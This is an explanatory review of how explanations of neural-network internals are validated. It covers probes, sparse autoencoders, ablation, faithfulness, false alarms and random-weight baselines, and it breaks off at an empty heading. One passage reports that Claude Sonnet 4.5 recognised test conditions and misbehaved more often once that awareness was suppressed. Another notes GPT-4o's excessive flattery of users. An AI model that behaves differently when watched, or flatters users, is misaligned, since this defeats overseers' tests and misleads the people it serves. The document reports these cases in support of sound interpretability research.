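# Open problems in validating explanations of what happens inside neural networks

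## Explanations of network internals and why they are hard to check

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. Developers choose a design and a training procedure rather than writing those steps by hand. Training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. The finished network may work very well even though its developers have little idea how. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies a network's internals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add the condition that such work must intervene on the internals and establish what causes what, because observation alone yields only correlations.

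Research on network internals produces explanations, which are claims about what something inside a network represents or does, such as "this part responds to faces." An explanation may be wrong, and it is a hypothesis until somebody tests it.

### An X-ray classifier, taken apart

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) concerns a classifier that estimates the probability of a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, from a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the trapped air out. In the classifier's training data, every X-ray with a pneumothorax also showed a chest drain. A network can do well on those images by detecting either the collapsed lung or the tube, and nothing in the data favours one over the other. A network that relies on the tube could miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived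 and has no tube yet.

The network processes an image in layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before and computes new ones. The list of numbers a layer computes for a given X-ray is its activation. The weights stay the same from one patient to the next, but the activations change.

A unit is any single thing inside the network that an explanation describes. The simplest is a neuron, which is one number in an activation. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so there may be no neuron that responds only to chest drains. Researchers therefore also study directions. An activation with several hundred numbers is a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, and the network may represent "chest drain" by how far that point lies along a particular direction.

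One way to find a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a concept is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. For example, someone labels a few thousand X-rays as "drain" or "no drain", and the probe learns a weighted sum of the activation's numbers that separates the two groups. The weights of that sum are the direction. The method only works for concepts somebody has thought to label.

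A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃, … and approximates each activation h as a sum, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …, in which nearly all the z's are zero for any one image. Each direction then becomes a candidate unit. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied the technique to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports, and used a second AI model to name the units.

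Units work together. In the X-ray classifier, one unit might respond to thin bright lines, a later one might combine lines into tubes, and a third might raise the predicted probability. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that, according to some explanation, carries out a particular task.

Researchers experiment on these parts using ablation and patching. Ablation removes an internal value, for instance by setting it to zero. Patching replaces it with the value from another input. For example, a researcher might record the "drain" value from an X-ray with a tube and insert it while the network processes an X-ray without one. If the predicted probability of pneumothorax rises sharply, that value affects the output.

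### Split, describe, validate

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of explaining a network into three steps. Researchers first split the network into simpler parts, then describe each part by forming a hypothesis about its role. The third step is validation, in which they test the hypothesis and, if it fails, revise the description or split the network differently. For the X-ray classifier, an SAE might supply the parts. A researcher looks at the images that activate one unit most strongly, notices a tube in all of them, and labels the unit "chest drain detector". Many published explanations have stopped at about this point, before any validation.

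None of the three steps works well. According to Sharkey's review, when researchers inserted the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million directions into GPT-4, the model's language performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the reconstructions had missed a good deal of what the network does. Poor splits and mistaken descriptions can go unnoticed for years when validation is lax, as it often is. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers in the field commonly mistake hypotheses for conclusions, which they attribute to the time and mental labour that proper testing takes. Barez and colleagues point to incentives. Papers tend to show selected examples on which a method does well, leave out comparisons with simple alternatives, and put more effort into showing that people can understand the output than into checking whether it matches the network.

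Even researchers who take the last step can end up without an answer. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a network that cuts each image into 196 square patches and has 144 attention heads, components that control how much information flows from each patch. On an X-ray with a text label in the top-left corner, one head put 34.6% of its attention on a single corner patch, where an even spread would give about 0.5%. In 123 of 200 X-rays, it attended to the corner more than twice as strongly as to the middle of the image. They described it as a head that reads annotations. When they painted over the corner with realistic tissue texture, the head's attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images, as expected if it reads annotations.

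Then they ablated the head in a classifier fine-tuned on chest X-rays. The predicted diagnosis changed in 10 of 200 images, about as often when the head had focused on the corner (4.9%) as when it had not (5.2%). Ablating two more suspect heads as well doubled the number of changes, which again were not concentrated in the images where the first head had focused on the corner.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the information from the label in many places, so that removing a few leaves the others intact. That could be right, but the result would look the same if the classifier did not use the label. They take the experiment with three heads to exclude a weak or unimportant signal, but it does not exclude this possibility. Their description of the head is also doubtful. In an earlier test they covered the corner with a flat grey square, and the head's attention to the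 corner increased even though the text was hidden. That fits a contrast detector better than a text detector, and the paper uses both descriptions. The study is small, and the head was found in a model trained on everyday images, before any training on X-rays. Although the researchers intervened on both the image and the network, it remains unclear what the head detects and whether it matters.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

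An explanation is faithful if it matches how the network computes its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers repeatedly conflated the two, often without saying which they were measuring.

"The network looks for the edge of the collapsed lung" is a very plausible explanation of the X-ray classifier because radiologists do roughly that, but it is unfaithful if the classifier actually responds to the tube. True explanations can also sound implausible. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, a mathematical tool for analysing waves that no person would use for this task. Anyone who screened explanations for plausibility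 would have rejected both of these true ones.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation can be worse than none. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the program actually reached that prediction. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the general danger as unsupported confidence, where people trust the system more than they have reason to. This worry has grown with tools that describe a network's internal state directly in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description saying that a model is deciding to soften bad news. A reader would accept such a description at once, but it may have nothing to do with what the model computed.

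An explanation can be useful without being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary tool that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. The tool highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, so they make better decisions with the tool than without it, even though the specific words and marks it highlights are random.

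Faithfulness probably has to be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation short enough for a person to follow leaves things out, so it will misdescribe the network on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg think a perfectly faithful explanation is unlikely ever to be found, and would rather know how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs. For example, "The classifier relies on the tube" might be true for nearly all X-rays from one hospital but false for X-rays of children.

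### The missing answer key

In principle, a radiologist can easily check the classifier's diagnoses by examining the patient, perhaps with a better scan. Checking an explanation of the classifier the same way would require ground truth, which here means the correct explanation, known independently of the method being tested. Nobody has that for a network trained in the ordinary way.

Anyone with a neural network's file can print every weight and follow every multiplication, but explanations of the network are still hard to check because those weights and multiplications are what need explaining. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, since anyone who understood the network well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Asking more people, or more expert ones, only gives a more precise measure of plausibility, which is how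 convincing people find the explanation. Correct answers, such as the true diagnoses for a medical network, cannot establish faithfulness either, because they show what the network should have concluded and an explanation must also account for its mistakes.

Researchers are left with indirect evidence. They work out what should happen if an explanation is true and check whether it does, or they test their methods on models with a known answer built in. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available measures of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to another. Without ground truth, it is hard to know which measure to trust.

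Several explanations can also pass the same tests. An explanation is identifiable when the available evidence singles it out from all its rivals. Barez and colleagues describe a case from pure mathematics, where one would most expect certainty. Researchers trained small networks on group operations, which are rules for combining two objects into a third, such as following one shuffle of a row of cards with another. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm using representation theory, which turns such operations into matrices. A year later Stander and colleagues argued that this account was incomplete and offered one based on cosets, the equal blocks into which a group can be divided. In 2025 Wu and colleagues found both accounts incomplete and proposed a broader one that included them. The first two explanations were evidently not identifiable, even though all three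 teams had done serious reverse engineering on networks far smaller than any commercial model.

### The claims that need checking

Most explanations of network internals claim that a network relies on a spurious feature, that it has learned some concept, or that a component does a certain job.

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. For a network that is supposed to find collapsed lungs, a chest drain is one example. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which one of the top concepts behind a model's sorting of chest X-rays into normal and abnormal was labeled "wiring" and responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. To show that a model uses a spurious feature, researchers need separate evidence that the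 feature is spurious and that the model relies on it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, an AI judge looks at the image regions where an SAE unit is most active and scores them from 0, for real signs of a collapsed lung, to 10, for a cue such as a tube or a hospital's text marking. A score of 10 means that relying on the cue would be wrong, but it doesn't show whether the classifier relies on it.

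Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is recognisable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Saying that the X-ray network has learned the concept of a chest drain may mean only that its activations contain information about chest drains, or that the network also uses that information. A successful probe supports the first reading. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

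The explanation of the corner-watching head is an example of a claim that a component does a certain job. A full description of a job covers what activates the component and what effects it has later in the network, and evidence about one is only weak evidence about the other. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had a good deal of evidence about what activates the head but almost none about its effects.

An audit relies on all of these kinds of claims. The auditor examines a model for unwanted behaviour or goals without knowing in advance what, if anything, is wrong with it. An auditor of the X-ray classifier might train probes for drains, wires and hospital labels, look through SAE units for other suspicious cues, and ablate whatever seems to matter. Each finding is an explanation, so any weakness in how the auditor checked it also weakens the audit. Auditors need to be particularly careful when they find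 nothing wrong. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, although there may be one in the other 70%. They recommend that auditors state which parts they searched and limit the claim to those parts.

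## What makes a good validation test

A validation test is a procedure whose result depends on whether the explanation is true. For example, a unit may be thought to detect chest drains because the images that most activate it show tubes. Finding those tubes is not yet a validation test, because a unit that responds to any thin bright line might be most activated by the same images.

Passing a validation test is evidence for an explanation only if the explanation is more likely to pass when it is true than when it is false. The ratio of these probabilities, P(pass | true) / P(pass | false), measures how strong the evidence is. If the ratio is 1, the test result provides no evidence either way.

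Many researchers lack a test that meets this definition. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which mostly measures plausibility. Eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The survey is small, and people who like these methods may have been more willing to answer it. Moshkovitz and colleagues also had an AI model classify 617 conference papers from 2023 and 2024. The model classified 56% as claiming to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation was supposed to achieve.

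### Seven requirements

Seven requirements follow from the definition, and a test that breaks any of them gives false explanations a way to pass.

A good validation test must be able to show that an explanation is wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim falsifiable if a targeted test could in principle prove it wrong. The ablation of the attention head that attends to the corner did not meet this standard, because the researchers kept their claim that the classifier uses the text label even when the diagnoses hardly changed. They could have avoided this by writing down beforehand which result would count against the claim.

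A good validation test must count false alarms as well as hits. If a test used only X-rays with chest drains, a unit that is active on every X-ray would score perfectly as a drain detector. The test also needs X-rays without drains, so that it can count the unit's activity on them as false alarms.

The person using the method must not know the answer beforehand. Interpreting a network involves many small choices, such as which units to look at and when to stop looking. Someone who knows that a colleague trained the classifier to rely on drains can keep searching until a unit looks like a drain detector, and will probably find one even if the method is useless. In a fair test, the colleague would pick one of several cues to train the classifier on and keep the choice secret.

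A good validation test must use inputs that played no part in forming the explanation. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" needs a grammatical gender. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the translation masculine. If that neuron detects doctors, the model is biased, but if it detects men, the model is just applying Spanish grammar. Both explanations fit the training data perfectly, and more sentences of the same kind would not help to tell them apart. A sentence about a male nurse might, because he is a man but not a doctor. The same problem arises with real models. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which people interpreted the same directions in the model's activations very differently depending on which collection of text the examples came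 from.

A good validation test must compare the method against simpler ones, the simplest being random choice. Li and colleagues used probes to pick out 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads as the ones that represent truthfulness, and editing those heads made the model's answers more truthful. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated the experiment and also edited randomly chosen heads. With the original kind of edit, the 16 selected heads did far better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random sets often did as well as the selected one, and both came close to retraining the whole model for truthfulness. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective as retraining, and none of the five had scored well on the probes.

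The successful edits were therefore no evidence that truthfulness is located in the 16 heads. Wang and Veitch studied only one model and one set of 817 questions, but one counterexample is enough to show that inferring location from successful edits is unsafe. Their first comparison with random heads was also misleading because the original edit suited the selected heads better, which shows that a baseline needs as much care as the method it checks.

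The result must be stable across seeds and settings. A random seed is a number that sets the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. If a researcher finds a drain unit with one SAE but not with four others that differ only in their seed, the finding depends on the seed at least as much as on the classifier. Stability alone is not enough, because a method that labels every unit "chest drain" would give the same result every time, whether or not the labels were correct.

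Finally, the test conditions must resemble real use, including bad cases. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives an example of tests that failed this requirement. Anthropic's usual alignment tests found no misbehaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Those tests measured behaviour, but an explanation checked only under test conditions could likewise fail in real use.

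### False alarms when flaws are rare

Suppose a tool catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. An auditor uses it on 1,000 models, of which 2%, or 20, are flawed. The tool flags 18 of the 20 flawed models. It also flags 98 of the 980 sound ones, so only 18 of its 116 alarms are right:

P(flawed | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 15.5%

On a benchmark where half the models are flawed, 90% of the same tool's alarms would be right. A developer could honestly publish that figure, but it would badly mislead an auditor who relied on it.

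Catching more flawed models would barely make the tool's alarms more reliable. Even if it caught all 20, only 17% of its alarms would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, without catching any more flawed models, would raise the figure to 65%. The original tool is still useful for screening, because only 2 of the 884 models it clears (about 0.2%) are flawed, and the models it flags can be investigated further.

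False positives are a worse problem when researchers search through the units of a single model. If a check wrongly accepts one direction in a thousand, searching a sparse autoencoder's 16 million directions for signs of deception will turn up about 16,000 false discoveries.

### Ways of testing an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues treat validating an explanation as checking whether it predicts the network's behaviour well. A common approach is to describe the same component with a second method. If the two descriptions conflict, at least one needs revising. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both descriptions may be wrong because they were based on the same unrepresentative images.

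A more direct test is to predict activations. Someone who has read the description "chest drain detector", but has not seen the unit's activations, estimates how active the unit will be on new X-rays. An AI model can also make these estimates, which makes it practical to repeat the test for thousands of units. Predicting activations only tests whether the description captures what activates the unit, so researchers can also test its effects by predicting how ablating it will change later units.

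Predicting unusual failures is harder. In 2020, Hilton and colleagues used their explanation of a game-playing agent to account for the cases where the agent missed its maximum reward. Others have used an explanation to construct an input that fools the network. A researcher studying the X-ray classifier might paste a tube onto an image of healthy lungs and predict that the classifier will diagnose pneumothorax. This is a strong test because few people would expect that diagnosis unless they believed the explanation.

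Researchers can also rebuild part of the network by hand. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues did this for neurons that detect curves in images, replacing them with simple parts designed from their explanation. If the explanation leaves out something important, the rebuilt network should perform worse. Another option is to test an explanation method on a toy network with hand-set weights, so the correct explanation is known.

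The last group of tests puts explanations to practical use. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used an explanation to edit a large language model, and its behaviour changed as they had predicted. Sharkey and colleagues' highest standard is that a method should beat the alternatives at a real engineering task, in a fair comparison that wasn't chosen to favour it. By the time of their 2025 review, the methods tested this way had not proved consistently useful.

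### Five dimensions

With so many possible tests, researchers can run several and report only the one that went best. Barez and colleagues want them to evaluate every method on the same five dimensions and publish all the results.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores that a method gives to components match their real effects? | Ablate or patch the components and correlate the effects with the scores |
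| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs on which intervening on them has a noticeable effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Repeat the analysis with new seeds, settings and paraphrased inputs |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Ablate them, then ablate everything else, then check other behaviours |
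| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | How much more often people predict the model's output correctly when they have it |

Barez and colleagues admit that their measures are not the only reasonable ones. A measure of completeness called loss recovery shows how much the choice can matter. Loss is a measure of a model's error, so lower is better. Researchers record it with the model's own activations, with an SAE's reconstructions in their place, and with the activations ablated:

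loss recovery = (L_reconstructed − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

Suppose a model's original loss is 2.0 and the SAE's reconstructions raise it to 2.4. If researchers ablate by setting the activations to zero and the loss rises to 10, the SAE recovers 95% of the performance. If they substitute average activations and the loss rises to 4, the same SAE recovers 80%. Barez and colleagues allow either kind of ablation, so a score means little unless the paper states which one it used.

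Any threshold for success may be arbitrary, and testing all five dimensions could be impractical for large models. Human studies are slow and subjective. A method that does well on factual recall may also do badly on reasoning.

The framework meets several of the seven requirements. It includes stability, comparisons with random directions and single neurons, and human predictions about new inputs. But it does not require hiding the answer from the investigator. It deals with false alarms mainly through specificity, which concerns one component's effects on other behaviours, so a tool could do well on all five dimensions and still flag too many sound models.

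### Four kinds of failure

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many small regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems, including methods that find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights.

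The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as "what happens to the diagnosis if this activation is set to zero?" If D measures the gap between the network's real answer and the one that explanation e gives, then the explanation's overall error is the average gap over all the questions of interest:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

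Estimation error arises because researchers have a limited number of inputs and runs. It includes results that change with the random seed, which researchers can guard against by repeating the analysis with other seeds and settings. It also includes chance findings, such as the apparent brain activity in an fMRI scan of a dead salmon, and counting false positives guards against these.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind has a large error L(e). For example, the X-ray classifier might recognise different types of tube in different ways, with no single direction for "chest drain", but a search for one direction would still return its best candidate. To guard against this, researchers need a test that can reject even the best candidate. They need to report how much error remains and be prepared to conclude that no explanation of this kind fits. Testing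 on inputs not used in the search also helps, because a poor explanation can look good on the data that produced it.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations have equally low error, as with the neuron that could detect either doctors or men. New inputs solve the problem if the explanations predict different results for them, but none of the seven requirements guarantees that they will. Two different circuits could each be enough to produce the same behaviour, and both could pass every test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions or, if those fail, reporting all the remaining explanations instead of picking one.

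The remaining failure is measuring something other than what the researcher claims to measure. A researcher might show that a probe can read "chest drain" from the activations and then report that the classifier uses that information. Requiring that a test be able to come out negative guards against this, as long as researchers apply the requirement to the claim they actually make. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, comparing results with those from randomised networks also catches many of these failures.

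Papers often seem to claim more than their evidence supports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels of claim, each needing stronger evidence than the one before. For an X-ray classifier, one could claim that an activation is correlated with the diagnosis, that changing it changes diagnoses on average, or that changing it would have altered the diagnosis for one particular patient. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which Joshi and colleagues counted as strong. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that half the findings are unreliable.

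### Usefulness as the standard

Stephen Casper, one of the co-authors of Sharkey's review, has argued that explanations should be judged by their usefulness for engineering. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary networks come without ground truth.
2. Researchers' intuitions are a poor substitute. They favour methods that work on simple mechanisms, and they encourage people to show only their best examples.
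3. Numerical measures and falsifiable hypotheses are not enough either. If every team invents its own measure, it can choose one that makes its method look good, or score the method on the same quantity that it was trained to optimise.
4. Practical tasks, such as finding inputs that make a network fail or repairing a fault, are harder to game and matter in their own right.
5. Researchers should therefore judge explanations by how much they help with such tasks, compared with other tools.

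Nanda and colleagues have adopted a version of this view. They measure progress with proxy tasks, which are concrete problems that stand in for a larger goal, and they accept a proxy only if success on it would convince them that they had made progress toward that goal. They came to this position partly through their own work on SAEs. For much of 2024 they tried to improve how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations with few active directions, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. They learned more by testing a practical prediction, that probes built on SAE units would cope better with unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, and found it largely false.

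The weak point in Casper's argument is the step from 4 to 5. Someone may be able to complete a practical task with a false explanation, even if the task is hard to game. An engineer who believed that truthfulness was located in Li's 16 attention heads could have edited them and made the model more truthful. Many editing experiments have this weakness. Hase and colleagues had already pointed out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that a successful edit does not show that the edited component was necessary or the best place to edit.

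True explanations can also be useless. The small network that adds numbers on a clock face does seem to use Fourier transforms, but nobody needs a neural network for that task. A test that measured only usefulness would score this explanation lower than the false one about truthfulness.

Even when an edit works, the truth of the explanation behind it matters once conditions change. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares fixes judged only by whether they work to toggling settings in broken software until it runs again, which gives no idea of when it will next break. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a benchmark of usefulness can also reward spurious findings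 if it has no random baseline.

Practical tasks can still serve as validation tests if a false explanation would probably fail them. Pasting a tube onto an image of healthy lungs is a fairly good test by this standard, especially if the researcher also pastes on other bright shapes and predicts that they will have no effect. Editing 16 heads is not, as the results with random heads showed. Beating rival tools at an engineering task is good evidence that a method is worth using, but much weaker evidence that any particular explanation is true.

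Gao prefers to test understanding directly. In one such test, researchers replace a model's activations with ones simulated from the written explanations and check whether the model performs as well as before. But at the end of 2025, every existing technique scored zero on the strictest measures of this kind that Gao and colleagues could devise, so they had to use weaker ones. For now, practical tasks are a better way to compare methods, because a test that every method fails cannot show which is better.

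Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, favours methods with a clear path from analysis to improving a model, but accepts that this preference could narrow the field. Potts also could not point to an interpretability success story in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used an explanation of its internals.

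## Testing explanation methods against random baselines

If a method gives equally convincing explanations of a trained network and an untrained one, its explanations are not evidence that it found anything the trained network learned. Researchers check for this with a random baseline. They apply the method to a network with random weights, or replace something the method normally learns with random numbers, and see how much worse the results become.

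### From the dead salmon to saliency maps

The dead salmon study is the simplest case. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) tested 8,064 voxels (small cubes of the scan) for a change in signal while a photograph was showing. Their threshold allowed one false positive per thousand tests, so about eight voxels should have passed by chance. Sixteen passed, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. When they corrected for the number of tests, none passed, even at a much looser threshold.

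*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) ran a similar check on saliency maps, a popular way of explaining image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind, the gradient map, shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for the predicted class. Guided backpropagation discards negative values during that calculation, which gives cleaner pictures.

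Adebayo and colleagues took Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and replaced its learned weights with random ones, block by block, starting at the output end. After each step they compared the new saliency map with the original. Gradient maps changed a great deal, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when no learned weights were left. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network, produced pictures strikingly similar to the guided backpropagation maps. People who judged these maps by eye would have found them convincing, because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird".

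In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. A network can memorise shuffled labels, but its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for such a network's answer.

Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the image, so the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks had been randomized. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the answer, lost their correlation with the original almost immediately. The method therefore passed only when the comparison included the signs.

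### Misleading passes and failures

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a method can fail the weight test because of the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A correct map of a trained network should highlight it, but a network with random weights may also preserve its shape. The two maps then look alike, and the method fails the test even if it works.

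The researchers designed tasks without this problem. In one, each image put an object from one group, such as an espresso, beside an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the espresso's group determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso in the trained network but both objects in the random one. The gradient map did the same, so the results gave no reason to prefer either method. The evidence consists of example maps that the researchers judged by eye, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on learned weights.

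A method can also pass the weight test for a bad reason. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two unrelated noise maps have almost no similarity. Gradient maps are noisy, which gives them an unfair advantage. Guided backpropagation did worse than gradient maps in the weight test, but it did better when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images to see which parts affected the classifier's answer.

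They also objected to randomising a network from the top. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whatever its weights, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the top layers are randomised. This objection no longer applies once every layer is random, as at the end of Adebayo's experiment, though Yona and Greenfeld's still does. The weight test can raise serious doubt about a method, but it is a poor way to rank methods.

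### A randomised BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a version of the salmon experiment with the language model BERT. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. For each layer, they computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then tested whether each component correlated with the review being positive. Although the network had not been trained, some correlations were significant at the 5% level.

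Simple arithmetic predicts this. Suppose a researcher tests 20 components in each of 12 layers, which makes 240 tests. At the 5% level, about 12 will be false hits:

240 × 0.05 = 12

If the tests are independent, the chance of getting no false hits is 0.95²⁴⁰, or about one in 220,000. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false hit below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 240 ≈ 0.0002. The researchers did not expect their correlations to remain significant after this correction.

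Those correlations were flukes, which makes them the easy case. A probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and correcting for multiple tests does not remove this kind of result, because the information is really there. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a review containing "terrible" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. Collecting more reviews would only make the result more significant. The probe showed only that sentiment could be read from the activations, so it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

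A better test compares the trained network with many random copies instead of with guessing. If B is the number of random copies, the p-value, which is small when a random copy would rarely do so well, is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number of copies can give a significant result.

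The researchers tried this with 100 random copies. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Averaging over a sentence keeps a good deal of information about which words it contains, even in a random copy, and that is probably enough to predict the sentiment of many reviews.

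They also tested whether a small language model, Pythia-160m, represents geography. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from the embeddings of their names, accounting for about 45% of the variation. After the embeddings passed through random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The last trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they added something, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

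### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained SAEs on the activations of the Pythia transformer language models, which have from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on the activations of three random versions of each model. The first version used the model's starting weights, before any training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third also had new random weights but kept the trained embeddings.

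An AI model described 100 units sampled from each sparse autoencoder, using text that activated each unit. Given only a unit's description and some passages with tokens marked, an AI model then judged which passages had marks on the tokens that activated the unit. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In smaller models the random versions scored worse, and a 2023 study of a one-layer model also found a clear difference. As a control, Heap and colleagues kept a trained model's weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers. The scores fell to about chance level. This confirms that the procedure does not give every SAE a high score, but the control is weak because it destroys any link between the text and the activations.

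Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve structure that is already in its input. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary D, so that x = Dz and most of the numbers in z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but z has not, so an SAE trained on the output could find units that are active on the same inputs as before. Real networks also contain steps other than simple multiplication. In small experiments, these steps seemed to make activations easier to write as sparse sums, even when the input was noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia. In either case, an SAE might correctly describe a random network that does little more than pass along its input words.

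Heap and colleagues measured whether each unit's activity was spread over many tokens or concentrated on a few. In trained models, activity was spread over more tokens in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In random models, units in later layers still mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* gave this as the likely reason for the similar scores of trained and random models. "Active on the word 'file'" is about the easiest description to check, so such units will score well. The thread also quotes the 2023 Anthropic study, in which researchers found many single-token units in a random model and could make little sense of the others.

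This is a good reason to distrust the average score, but it does not show that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and Heap and colleagues do not claim it does. They cite a chess experiment in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, is probably harder to read directly from the input than a word is.

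### Random parts inside the autoencoder

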